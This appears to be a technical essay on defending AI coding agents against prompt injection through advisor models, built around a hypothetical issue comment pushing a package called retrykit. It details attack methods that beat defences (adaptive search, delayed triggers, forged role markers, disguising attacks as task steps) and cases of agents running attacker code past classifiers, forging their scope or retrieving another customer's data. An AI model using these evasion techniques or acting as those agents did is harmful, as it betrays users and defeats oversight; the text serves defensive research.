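The simplest marks are delimiters, which show where outside text begins and ends. Spotlighting, a 2024 technique, uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and adds an instruction on how the model should treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model is more likely to keep following it.

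Marks work better if the model has been trained to follow them. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy. They generated conflicts between instructions at three levels of authority and trained GPT-3.5 to follow the instruction with more authority. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), this made the model more robust to such conflicts. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and trains the model to prefer the right response more strongly when the conflicting levels are further apart.

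Only someone who can fine-tune the model can use this defence, as *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes. A developer who rents a closed model must rely on the provider's training.

Such training can work well against standard attacks. Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open model trained to treat instructions in outside data as content. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that this training reduced the success rate of ordinary injections from 18.7% to 0.0% across 2,002 runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks.

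The same model failed in 11.8% of runs when the planted instruction was meant to take effect only after a later user message. By then, the instruction was part of the conversation history, and the message that triggered it was harmless and came through a trusted channel. Advice can have the same delayed effect because Anthropic's tool keeps earlier advice in the history. For example, a recommendation to use retrykit "when you next change the network code" could take effect many steps later.

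Training a model to trust privileged roles also makes it more important to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that such a model gives more influence to any text with a privileged label, including an attacker's text disguised with forged role markers. Anthropic's tool returns advice as a tool result, which has low privilege. If a developer built their own advisor and pasted its replies into a system or user message, any attacker's text in them would gain higher privilege too.

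### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests with fixed attacks are weak evidence of security, because a real attacker will change a text that doesn't work. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. In one of their methods, an automated search, a language model proposes variations on a planted text, the attacker tries them on the defended system, and the most successful ones become the starting point for the next round.

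AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting and sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded over 95% of the time against both. Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate, and the search reached 96%. An online competition with more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

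Separate models that screen text for injections also performed poorly. The search beat three of these detectors more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful, and a common technique was to present the attacker's task as a required step in the user's task. The retrykit comment already does roughly this by presenting the package as the way to make the test pass.

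Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker generous conditions, including a large computing budget and feedback from the defended system. They tested whether each defence could be broken, but did not measure how hard that was. An attacker who posts an issue comment can't watch a stranger's agent at work, but can rent the same model, install the same tools and rehearse the attack on that setup.

Later results are less extreme, but adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares seven defences, including spotlighting and Meta-SecAlign. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, at 11.5 percentage points.

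Frontier models are harder to attack. Hofer and colleagues found that texts optimised against small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker needs access to the target model. With that access, their better method succeeded in 5% of single attempts, and at least one of four attempts succeeded in 30% of cases. The two figures must count attempts differently, because four attempts at a 5% rate can give at most 20%. An attacker who can post several comments still has a better chance than the rate for a single attempt suggests.

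Labeling text as the advisor's probably helps less against bad advice on the user's own task than against orders to do something else, because the label doesn't show whether the text is true.

### How much a fixed format can carry

A developer can instead restrict what the advisor can express. codex-in-claude returns each review as a structured record that includes a verdict of "pass", "concerns", "fail" or "unknown" and a confidence of "low", "medium" or "high". There are 4 × 3 = 12 combinations, so the two fields together carry at most log₂(12), or about 3.6 bits. Identifying one package in a registry of a million takes about 20 bits, so a single verdict with its confidence can't specify retrykit, let alone a command to install it.

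The rest of the record can hold instructions. Each finding includes text fields for the evidence, the risk and a recommendation, and the record also has a summary, a list of next steps and Codex's raw response. In the documentation's example, Codex reviews some retry code and recommends resetting a delay after each success. The same field could recommend retrykit or hold any other instruction that fits. The structure makes the reply easier for software to process but provides no protection if the executor reads those fields.

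The developer could pass the executor only the verdict, the confidence, and each finding's severity, file and line number. In the documentation's example, the executor would then be told that line 42 of `retry.py` has a serious fault, but not that the delay never resets, which it would have to find itself. The software would also have to check that the file exists, so that nobody could hide a message in an invented file name.

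Even this restricted reply can do harm. If the executor has already installed retrykit, and Codex has read the attacker's documentation before reviewing the change, Codex may return a false "pass". That reply contains no instruction, but it can end the task with the package still in place. OpenAI's plugin has an optional gate that makes Claude Code wait for Codex's approval. When the user has turned it on, Codex's yes-or-no answer determines whether the work is finished.

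The harm therefore depends more on what the bits control than on how many there are. A developer could let "concerns" or "fail" trigger more work but never let "pass" cancel a check that would otherwise run. A false "pass" would then leave the project about as safe as it would be without a reviewer, and a false "fail" would waste time.

### Advice from a fixed menu

Restricted advice can still be useful. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) describes an advisor that mostly chooses from fixed lists, although the aim was better performance and not security. A small model reads each task and fills in a form with an overall strategy, some details such as the length of the answer, and several "directives", which are short pieces of guidance such as to cover every company named in the question. Ordinary software turns each choice into text using fixed templates and adds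 it to the prompt of the executor, which is free to ignore it.

Koyluoglu built the lists from the executor's past mistakes. A strong model wrote a note on each failure, and similar notes were grouped into categories with specific fixes. For a financial research agent, this produced four strategies and 103 directives. Choosing one directive carries about 6.7 bits (log₂ 103), nearly twice as much as codex-in-claude's verdict and confidence together. But an attacker who steered the advisor could only make it select the wrong directives, not write a new one.

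The model that wrote the training examples had seen the correct answers, so Koyluoglu limited it to the lists of fixed wording to prevent it from revealing those answers in its advice. The same restriction should also keep an attacker's wording out of the advice.

The advisor raised the finance agent's score on the FrontierFinance benchmark from 52.9% to 56.6%. In a separate test using advice from the model that had seen the answers, removing the directives eliminated the entire gain. Here, advice from a closed list was useful by itself.

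The results on WebShop, a simulated online shop, are less encouraging for security. Advice increased the share of purchases that met every requirement from 3.8% to 23.2%. In this task, the advisor copies product options, such as size and colour, from the customer's request into a field that isn't limited to a fixed list. Advice on the options alone achieved 19.4%, so most of the improvement came from that field. Copying is fairly safe in WebShop because the text comes from the user. If a coding advisor copied a package name from an issue comment, retrykit would reach the coding agent.

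A menu for coding could include "check which clock the test uses", "check how the delay is calculated", and approved packages. But it wouldn't cover problems that nobody anticipated, which are often the ones an executor most needs advice on.

### Numbers and fixed choices in place of text

Jacob and colleagues tested restricted formats as a security measure. They split an agent into a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text, and a privileged model, which chooses actions. The quarantined model can send the privileged model only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. They also limit the length of any list it sends, because an attacker might otherwise encode a message in a long series of numbers.

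Their bug-fixing agent faces much the same problem as the executor in the retry example. It works from a public bug report to which an attacker has added an instruction to create an unrelated file. The quarantined model reads the report, explores the code and fills in a form with one of about 50 bug types, an estimate of how complex the fix will be, and the file number and line numbers of any suspicious code.

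A planner that hasn't seen the report uses the form to write three possible plans. Another quarantined model, which has seen the report, chooses the best plan and returns only its number. The privileged model then fixes the bug in a clean copy of the repository.

| Agent | Model | Tasks solved, no defence | Tasks solved, with defence | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
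| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The protection didn't reduce performance in shopping and scheduling, where the privileged model needs only review scores or a list of times. In bug fixing, the agent failed to fix about a third of the bugs it could otherwise fix. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in real bug reports, which the form can't convey. They also had to do considerable testing before settling on a form.

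Syed and colleagues warn against directly comparing defences that work at different layers, and the zeros here show why. Meta-SecAlign's 0.0% was measured on one set of attacks, and other attacks produced a higher rate. In Jacob and colleagues' design, the privileged model never receives the attacker's text, so an attacker can't give it an instruction by improving the wording.

But an attacker can still mislead it. A false bug report could lead the quarantined models to point at the wrong lines or choose a poor plan. Jacob and colleagues' form would block the name "retrykit" but could still pass on a false claim about where the fault lies. They acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent misinformation, which they exclude from their definition of prompt injection.

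In a consultation, the developer could apply the restriction to the advisor's reply alone. The executor would still read the full bug report, so the developer should lose little more than the benefit of having an advisor. This would also protect less, because the executor would see the comment recommending retrykit, and the restriction would only keep the advisor from endorsing retrykit by name.

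### A plan written before the agent reads untrusted text

In 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, the basis for the division into privileged and quarantined models. In its original form, the privileged model never receives the text that the quarantined model writes. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary and gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as "summary 1". The privileged model can use that name to have the software show the summary to the user.

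This protects the choice of actions but not the data used in them. If the plan is to pay the account mentioned in an email, an attacker can change the account number without changing the plan. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also protects the data. It uses information-flow control, which labels data by source and enforces rules on how a program may use it.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and describes how it works. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. Each value in the program has a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is ordinary code that can block the call based on those records.

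*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which an agent sends an email to an address that the quarantined model has extracted from an untrusted message. The address is labelled untrusted, and so is anything computed from it. The example's policy requires a trusted subject and body but allows an untrusted recipient, so an attacker could change who receives the email but not its subject or body. The labels mark which values are untrusted, but someone still has to decide which combinations of trusted and untrusted values are acceptable.

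### The retrykit comment under CaMeL

Suppose the executor were built like CaMeL, and the user asked it to fix the failing test using the linked issue. The privileged model, which has seen only the request and its tools, might write this plan:

1. Run the test and save the output.
2. Fetch the issue and save its text.
3. Give the output, the issue and the current code to the quarantined model, and have it write a corrected retry function.
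4. Put the corrected function into the file.
5. Run the test again.

No step in the plan installs a package, so the comment can't get the agent to make an installation call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes more generally that an injection can't add a call to a fixed plan.

The plan could also include a step to install whatever package the quarantined model recommends. The value "retrykit" would then carry a label showing that it depends on the public issue tracker. If the policy accepts package names only from the user or an approved list, the interpreter blocks the installation, even if the comment fully controls the quarantined model's recommendation.

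The corrected function is harder to handle because it also depends on the issue, which the quarantined model read before writing the function. If the policy prohibits such code in the project, the agent can't fix the bug this way, but if the policy allows it, the attacker may influence code that runs in the last step. A fixed sequence of tool calls therefore protects a coding agent less than an email assistant, since untrusted text usually remains text in an email task but can become part of a program in a coding task.

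*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists other limits. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so it would not help if the user pasted the whole issue, including the comment, into the request. It also assumes that the policies are correct, and several permitted steps may be harmful together. For example, one policy might allow the agent to edit the project's dependency list and another might allow it to run the build. If the build installs everything on the list, the agent can install retrykit without calling the installation tool.

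Labels can also miss influence that works through a decision. For example, a plan might install an approved library if the quarantined model's output indicates that one is necessary, and edit the code otherwise. The library's name is trusted and passes the policy, but the comment may have determined whether the agent installs it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that labels that track data but not such decisions are insufficient for some plans.

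### Advice that is meant to change the plan

CaMeL's guarantee depends on the privileged model finishing its plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. But Anthropic's suggested coding prompt has the executor ask for advice after that reading, when it has learned something new and may need to change its plan.

If the privileged model consults the advisor before writing the plan, the advisor has seen only the user's request. The issue comment can't affect its advice, but the advice is also poorly informed. A developer could instead put the advisor on the quarantined side, where it can read everything, but then its advice can only supply values for steps already in the plan. If the advisor concludes that the whole approach is wrong, that conclusion can't reach the privileged model.

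The remaining option is to let the privileged model read the advice and revise the plan. This is ordinary consultation, and it removes the guarantee because the advice may repeat the comment's content.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a more general version of this problem as a fundamental limitation of the dual LLM pattern, which can't handle a task if the necessary sequence of actions is specified in untrusted data. Debugging is often like this, since an error message determines what to look at next. A team could treat its own reviewed code and test results as trusted and let the privileged model read them, but the model still couldn't be allowed to read bug reports or the contents of outside packages.

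Some designs make the plan more flexible. FIDES, another system from 2025, writes the plan one line at a time and stores results in variables. f-secure also generates its steps gradually and, according to *SPA* (2026), prevents untrusted results from returning to the planner and influencing later steps. Jacob and colleagues report that the FIDES paper suggests, without testing the idea, that true-or-false values and fixed choices could safely return to the planner.

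An advisor in such a system might return "continue", "make a new plan" or "ask the user". The privileged model could then change course without reading text the attacker might have influenced. An attacker could trigger unnecessary replanning or keep a bad plan going, but couldn't dictate the next step. The privileged model also wouldn't know what was wrong with its plan. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent passed on much more information and still solved far fewer bugs.

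### Labels on ordinary advice

A developer can label advice by source without fixing the plan in advance. Under a cautious rule, advice inherits the labels of everything the advisor read. With Anthropic's tool, the advisor reads the whole transcript, so a single public comment makes all later advice untrusted, including sound advice about the test's clock. If the software blocked every risky action based on untrusted advice, the advisor would soon be of little use.

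Sending the advisor less context makes the labels more informative. If a codex-in-claude question leaves out the issue comment, the advice doesn't have to inherit the comment's label. But the software would also have to record every file and web page that Codex opened while answering.

Such records could correct the impression that the comment and the advisor are separate sources recommending retrykit. In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) propose a test for whether two claims support each other independently. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the sets of recognised original sources behind the two claims. The claims are independent only if neither set is empty and *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ = ∅, meaning they share no source. If the advisor relied on the comment, both recommendations lead back to it, so the advisor's endorsement adds no independent support.

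He and Yu designed their system to control what an agent claims about itself and its users, based on records of the evidence for each claim and the role it plays. They tested it on 24 cases they wrote by hand. Simple source labels let through 18 of 19 unsupported claims, while the full system let through none and still allowed all five supported ones. These cases check that the rules work as intended, but they involved no language model, so they don't show how well a system could extract claims and sources from real advice. The test of independence also depends on complete records. If Codex read the attacker's web page and the software didn't log it, the comment and the advice could still look like independent sources.

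## Checking the agent's actions after advice

Records of where advice came from can expose a false second opinion, but they don't show what will happen if the executor follows the advice, so a developer also has to check the executor's actions. Screening the advice beforehand isn't enough, because "use retrykit here" reads the same whether it started with an attacker or an honest reviewer. A filter strict enough to block that sentence would also block most good package recommendations.

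If the advice is encrypted, the developer's software can't screen it. But tool calls that run on the developer's machine have to be in plain text so that the harness can execute them. The software can therefore check actions, such as an installation, whether or not the advice is readable, though it may have to do so without access to the advisor's reasons.

### The retrykit change, from tool call to merge

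Suppose the executor accepts the advice and is about to install retrykit, replace the hand-written retry code with a call to the package, and record the choice in AGENTS.md. Such advice can do harm in five ways: through a command that runs immediately, a package, a flaw that takes effect later, an instruction or settings file, or a false verdict that removes a check.

Permission rules apply first. The harness checks each tool call against lists of actions the executor may take freely, must ask about or may never take. A rule can keep the executor from running the package manager or editing AGENTS.md. But permission rules don't check whether retry code is correct, so a delayed flaw can enter any file the executor may edit. They also can't detect a false verdict, since skipping a check involves no tool call.

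Developers often set looser rules than this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users have written their own rules allowing shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can do nearly everything a shell command can, including installing a package.

Software can next verify the package by looking up who published retrykit and when, searching for it in databases of known vulnerabilities, and confirming that the downloaded file matches the registry's published hash. If the developer requires packages to be several months old, a week-old retrykit fails. These checks establish the package's identity and history, but not whether its publisher is honest. Pinning the package to an exact version keeps out a later malicious release until someone changes the pinned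 version. Package verification doesn't cover the other four routes, including setup commands that bypass the package manager.

A sandbox limits what the package can do while the executor installs it and runs the test. If the sandbox contains no credentials and can connect only to the registry, malicious installation code has little to steal and few places to send it. This is the best protection against a command that does immediate harm. But the developer eventually takes the finished change out of the sandbox and merges it. The package, any flaw in the new code and the line in AGENTS.md can then affect colleagues' machines or production servers. A sandbox also can't detect a false verdict. An uneventful run is weak evidence that the package is safe, since NVIDIA's test library acted maliciously only when it detected Codex.

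The failing test now passes, which shows that the client retries. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find known dangerous patterns and might flag a retry loop with no limit. Developers usually run it on their own code, so it may never examine retrykit's. Neither check is designed to assess an instruction in AGENTS.md, and both come too late to stop a command that has already run. They also miss a delayed flaw that no test or pattern covers.

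A reviewer reading the diff would see retrykit in the dependency list, the new call and, if the executor committed it, the line in AGENTS.md. They could reject the change simply because a few lines of retry logic don't seem to need a new dependency. But the diff normally leaves out the package's own code, untracked files and commands that changed nothing in the project. It also doesn't show which checks were skipped.

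A false verdict can lead someone to skip any of these checks. Having software run them on every change, whatever the advisor or executor concludes, prevents this.

A person can approve or refuse an action at any of these points, and may know things that aren't in any rule, such as the team's recent decision to stop adding dependencies. Human approval could in principle block all five routes, but how much it blocks in practice depends on whether the person reads the request.

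### Rare attacks and tired reviewers

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is malicious, and a check catches 95% of malicious actions but also flags 2% of harmless ones. In 10,000 actions, it flags an average of 0.95 malicious actions and 0.02 × 9,999, or about 200, harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 199.98) ≈ 0.0047,

or about 1 in 211. The person who handles the alarms would dismiss about 210 false ones for each real one.

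These rates are invented, and nobody has established how often agents' actions are malicious in ordinary use. But the example shows that reducing false alarms can raise the share of alarms that are real more than catching more malicious actions does. If the check caught every malicious action, about 1 alarm in 201 would be real, hardly better than before. Halving the false alarms would raise the share to about 1 in 106.

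Experience with Claude Code suggests that people stop paying attention to its permission prompts. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of them. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. A controlled experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

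The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer who was. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automatic check. Still, the command was supposed to be obviously dangerous, and a request to install retrykit would look much more ordinary.

If the check in the example leaves the decision to a person, and people refuse 13.6% of the malicious actions it flags, the two together stop 0.95 × 0.136, or about 13%, of malicious actions. If the check blocked actions by itself, it would stop 95%, but it would also block about 200 harmless actions in every 10,000. The 13% estimate assumes that people are no more careful after an alarm than after an ordinary prompt, which may be too pessimistic.

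Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to disagree with than a shell command, and users presumably see fewer plans. A developer could therefore reserve human approval for infrequent, important decisions, such as adding a dependency or changing AGENTS.md, and have software handle the rest.

### Approval by a model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

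In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only six that it allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943. The comparison is fair for these commands, but installing a package like retrykit isn't clearly destructive, so the 89% doesn't apply to it.

Every attack on Claude failed in Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode, but this is weak evidence for the classifier because it had almost nothing to stop. Even with permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The Codex results are more informative about this kind of check. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review, Codex's equivalent of auto mode.

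Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave auto mode a harder test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the original had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

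*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study of an earlier version of auto mode, tested ambiguous requests instead of attacks. It found a far higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use, particularly because auto mode didn't monitor file edits. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, auto mode allowed edits inside the project directory by default. The delayed flaw could have entered the project that way without the classifier reviewing it. Anthropic's August announcement describes every tool call as passing through the classifier, so this may have changed.

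The main public test of whether a model's approval stops an attacker's code from running is Friendly Fire, a proof of concept from the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* dates it to 8 July 2026 and names Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov as its authors. They added hostile material to a local copy of geopy, an open-source Python library, and asked coding agents to test the library's security. The agents ran the attacker's program without asking the user for approval, which let the attacker execute code on the host machine.

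The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 in auto mode, and on Codex with GPT-5.5 in auto-review. Khlaaf and Milanov used Claude Code versions 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199, and Codex version 0.142.4. They developed the attack on Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the other models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that some files didn't belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected an inconsistency in the program, but both models still ran the program.

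Friendly Fire shows that the attack was possible. AI Now Institute reports repeated success on each model but gives no success rate. The demonstration stops once the attacker can execute code, and doesn't test an escape from a sandbox. The institute warns that sandboxes can have flaws, and cites two that others disclosed in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. The attack fell outside both companies' security disclosure policies. The institute contacted them anyway and offered to help them reproduce it, but doesn't report a reply from either.

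Sonnet 5 resisted every attempt in Trajectory Labs' test but ran the attacker's program in Friendly Fire. The two tests used Claude Code versions only a few releases apart. The different results are more likely due to the kind of attack than to the version change. Trajectory Labs' attacks aimed at outcomes such as data theft and fraud, which the user clearly hadn't asked for. In Friendly Fire, running the program looked like part of the security test that the user had requested. The retrykit recommendation also looks like part of the user's task.

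The institute concludes that no agent should read untrusted data if it can execute arbitrary code or reach critical systems. The rule is defensible for the safety-critical organisations the institute addresses, but in ordinary software development it would bar any coding agent with a shell from reading a public issue tracker.

Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode, which Johann Rehberger published on his blog, Embrace the Red, in August. Rehberger claims that the attack ran malicious code 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the compromise and issued a command to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the command.

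Willison later added a correction after a reader pointed out that the model never followed a malicious instruction, so the case was not prompt injection in the usual sense. The distinction matters little for a check on actions, because the classifier still let the harmful action through. But a scanner that looks for hostile instructions would have had none to find.

According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative". Its position was that auto mode is a convenience with a best-effort classifier, and that the real security boundary is operating-system isolation together with control of network traffic. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer than manual approval, because the classifier can be much better than a tired person and still fail against an attack designed for it.

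### Hiding outside text from the checker

Hostile text that misleads the executor may also mislead a checking model that reads it. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) tries to prevent this with a planner model that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. The planner lists the tool calls it expects the task to need, and software compares each call the agent proposes with that list. The software allows exact matches and rejects calls to unlisted tools. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another model decides whether the difference is harmless, such as a date in another format, or departs from what the user wanted.

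PlanGuard was tested on 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, using agents that ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. The agents were instructed to obey commands in tool results, so that the model's own resistance wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%, with a false positive rate of 1.49%. Comparing calls with the list alone stopped every attack, but it also blocked 27% of harmless actions in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other. The model that reviews arguments removed most of those false alarms without letting any attack succeed.

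This design works poorly for a coding agent. The planner can't predict the edit that will fix a test it hasn't seen, so most edits would go to the reviewing model. If the harness runs commands through a general shell tool, installing retrykit and running the test are calls to the same permitted tool, so the reviewing model would have to decide whether the package suits the task. It also reads the agent's reasoning, which the advice has already influenced.

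Gong and Deng acknowledge that PlanGuard can't verify values that come from outside content, such as the amount when a user asks the agent to pay a bill they received by email. They also assume that outside content shouldn't affect the agent's decisions when there is no attack, but this assumption doesn't hold for advice.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an auditor that never receives the raw outside text. The auditor receives the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call and a reduced history with tool names, arguments and short summaries or statuses of results. It checks whether the agent's role permits the tool, whether the purpose of the call follows from the user's request, and whether the arguments agree with the people, files and limits the user specified.

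If a call fails the audit, the auditor explains why and the agent gets one chance to revise it. This correction keeps the agent useful during an attack. In one comparison, agents under indirect attack completed 13.33% of the user's tasks when the auditor could only block calls, and 66.67% when it could ask for a correction. But the harness executes the revised call without another audit, so the agent that proposed the unsafe call still makes the final decision.

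Ying and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 0.65% with their defence. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, the defence cut the most effective attack's success rate from 45.14% to 0.69%. When there was no attack, tasks took about 1.4 times as long with the defence as without it. The auditor also resisted planted text aimed at the security check, but this test was narrower than the automated searches that broke other defences.

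AgentVisor would probably allow retrykit. A coding agent's role permits it to install packages, the user's request calls for working retries, and retrykit doesn't conflict with that request, which named no package. Hiding the issue comment from the auditor protects it from orders in the comment, but also removes the evidence that a stranger recommended the package.

Encrypting the advice has little effect on either design, because neither requires the advisor's text. It has more effect on a check meant to trace why the agent chose an action.

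### Attacks spread over several steps

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies staged prompt injection, in which planted content influences several connected steps while the agent carries on with the user's task. In one example, an agent processing refunds receives a tool result containing a false claim that an earlier refund never reached the customer. The agent checks the order, amount and payee against genuine records, accepts the claim and issues another refund of $3,612.59. It then lists the payment in an otherwise complete report.

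An executor that accepts false evidence for retrykit could behave much the same way. It might check that the package exists and that the retry code is faulty, but still rely on the attacker's claim about which package to use.

The researchers collected 479 confirmed attacks, 240 on Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and 239 on Codex with GPT-5.5. They generated attacks from recordings of normal tasks, discarded the ones that failed and had people review the rest. The collection therefore shows that these agents are vulnerable, but it can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed. The researchers paired each attack with a normal run and extracted 3,112 messages and tool calls that a checker might have to stop.

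Path-Aligned Attribution, a checker, divides a pending action into parts such as the recipient and the amount. For each part, a model identifies where the value came from and what led the agent to choose it. Ordinary code confirms that the passages the model quotes exist. The checker blocks an action only if text that an outsider could have influenced changed the action materially in a way the user's task doesn't justify. That text must also either have steered the decision without the authority to do so or conflict with other evidence.

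| Checker and its model | Attack actions blocked, Claude Code | Other actions blocked, Claude Code | Attack actions blocked, Codex | Other actions blocked, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-Aligned Attribution, Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 6.0% | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| Path-Aligned Attribution, GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 21.9% | 67.9% | 14.0% |
| ARGUS, Sonnet 5 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| ARGUS, GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |

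ARGUS, an earlier checker, also traces an action's sources. It didn't issue verdicts on final messages, so each of those counted as allowed. On tool calls alone, ARGUS with Sonnet 5 blocked 75% to 78% of attack actions, which was still fewer than Path-Aligned Attribution blocked, and it had more false blocks.

Blocking every action that outside text had influenced would have stopped 84% to 100% of harmless actions, which confirms the difficulty with cautious source labels. A coding agent can't do its work without reading outside text, so a checker has to determine what a source contributed.

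The share of correct blocks would also be much lower in ordinary use than in the benchmark. More than a third of the benchmark's actions were part of an attack, and about 92% of the blocks by Path-Aligned Attribution with Sonnet 5 on Claude Code were correct. If only 1 action in 10,000 were malicious, only about 1 block in 700 would be correct at the same detection and false-block rates. In the benchmark's harmless runs, the checker interrupted 5% to 7% of those it could interrupt, and withheld the final result in 8% to 14%.

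Path-Aligned Attribution was particularly weak on code review, where it caught between 33% and 78% of the attack actions across the four combinations of coding agent and checking model. In many misses, it rated the planted text's effect on the action as too small to matter. In others, it didn't link the agent's final message to a compromised report written earlier. A bad review can therefore get past the checker and reach an agent that will act on it.

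Liu and colleagues evaluated the checker on recordings, so they didn't measure how an agent would respond to a block. They also didn't test attacks on the checker, which reads the hostile text. They acknowledge that steering text disguised as data can get through if nothing visible contradicts it. The retrykit comment is an example if no one else on the issue tracker disputes it.

Encrypted advice would make this tracing harder for a checker on the developer's side. The checker could still find the package's name in the issue comment, but it couldn't quote the advisor's argument for retrykit. When it finds no passage that steered a decision, it treats the decision as the agent's own and has no grounds to block it.

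### Limiting what a compromised agent can reach

The checks above are meant to determine whether an action is good. Baig and colleagues instead assume that the attacker fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what arguments, and they limit what those calls can reach. For the agent that could read several customers' data, they have the server take the customer's name from a signed credential, so the agent can't get another customer's records even if an attacker makes it request them.

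The researchers' experiment shows why they don't rely on the agent's judgment. When the tool accepted a customer's name and the request had a plausible pretext, Claude Opus 5 retrieved the wrong customer's data in all 18 trials, while three GPT-5.6 models declined in all 15. After the researchers added a standing instruction never to retrieve another customer's data, neither group retrieved it in any of 33 trials. A developer would still have to test the instruction again for each new model and pretext.

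Of the 12 agents that forged their permitted scope when the tool no longer accepted a name, 11 ran on Gemini and one on GPT-5.4-mini. A signed credential prevents this because the agent can't forge the signature. The system also has to enforce the scope limit somewhere the agent can't bypass. Baig and colleagues' production system enforces it in application code, where a bypass would expose every customer. They designed a stronger version that the database enforces, but had tried it only on a local copy because changing the production database requires approval.

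For the retry task, a developer could give the executor a credential for a private registry that contains only approved packages, and block connections to the public registry. Installing retrykit would then fail even if the advisor, the executor and a checking model all approved it. Another credential could let the executor propose changes but not merge them, and the environment could contain no cloud keys.

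These limits work equally well with readable and encrypted advice, and they don't produce alarms that a tired person might approve by mistake. But they can't remove access that the task requires. The executor has to be able to edit the retry code to fix it, and an attacker who controlled the executor could use that permission to write a loop that retries forever.

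## Whether a second model lowers or raises the risk

Permissions can't rule out every bad edit, so much depends on whether the executor accepts a hostile suggestion. An advisor can make that more or less likely. It may notice that only a stranger's comment supports retrykit and advise against the package. Or it may believe the comment and recommend the package, and an executor that would have ignored the stranger then installs it because a more capable model recommended it.

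The same advisor could lower the risk on some occasions and raise it on others. Whether it makes the developer safer depends on how often it does each and how much the executor follows its advice.

### The break-even point

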